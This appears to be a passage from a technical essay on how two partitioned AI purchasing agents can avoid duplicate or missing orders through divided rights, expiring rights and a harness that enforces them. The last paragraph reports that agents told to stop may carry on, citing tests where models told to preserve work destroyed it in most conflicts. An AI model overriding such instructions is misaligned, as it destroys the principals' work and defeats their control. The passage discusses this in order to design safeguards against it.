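In the hardest case, A and B have no store that compares epochs, no voters and no model provider that both can reach, nor anything else in common. Suppose they are at different sites, buying equipment for the same company. The company needs one generator, the link between the agents fails, and each can order from a local supplier that doesn't know about the other agent.

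Two capable models that reason separately may not reach the same answer about which of them should buy. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents that have had no chance to agree on conventions, including in a narrow tunnel where they have to break a tie. Some agents write their strategy as a program. These programs scored clearly better when paired with themselves than with programs that other agents had written independently, because their strategies were incompatible.

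Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If each agent independently orders a generator with probability p, exactly one order goes out with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. At p = 1/2, the company gets two generators a quarter of the time and none another quarter of the time.

The company does better if it decides who may act before the link fails. It can divide the rights, as with shares of a stock, for example by letting only A buy generators and only B buy pumps. This prevents double orders however long the partition lasts, but if A crashes, nobody buys a generator until the link returns or someone intervenes.

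With local expiry, A's right to buy generators ends after 24 hours without contact, and B's begins once A's has certainly ended. Clock error adds less than nine seconds to B's wait if each clock gains or loses at most 50 millionths of the elapsed time. Unfinished orders are a bigger problem. If A places an order in the last hour and the supplier takes two days to accept or reject it, B may order a second generator in the meantime. A must therefore stop ordering early enough for every order to be settled before its right ends. Since no supplier checks the expiry, the program that carries out A's tool calls has to enforce it.

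For anything that the company has neither divided nor put under an expiring right, the agent's only safe choice is to stop and wait for a person. An agent told to stop may not do so if it has a good argument for carrying on. In tests by Junru Zhu and colleagues, small models told to preserve existing work still destroyed it in 73.3% of conflicts. The program around the agent can enforce the stop by withdrawing the tools for such actions as soon as contact is lost and leaving it the read-only ones.
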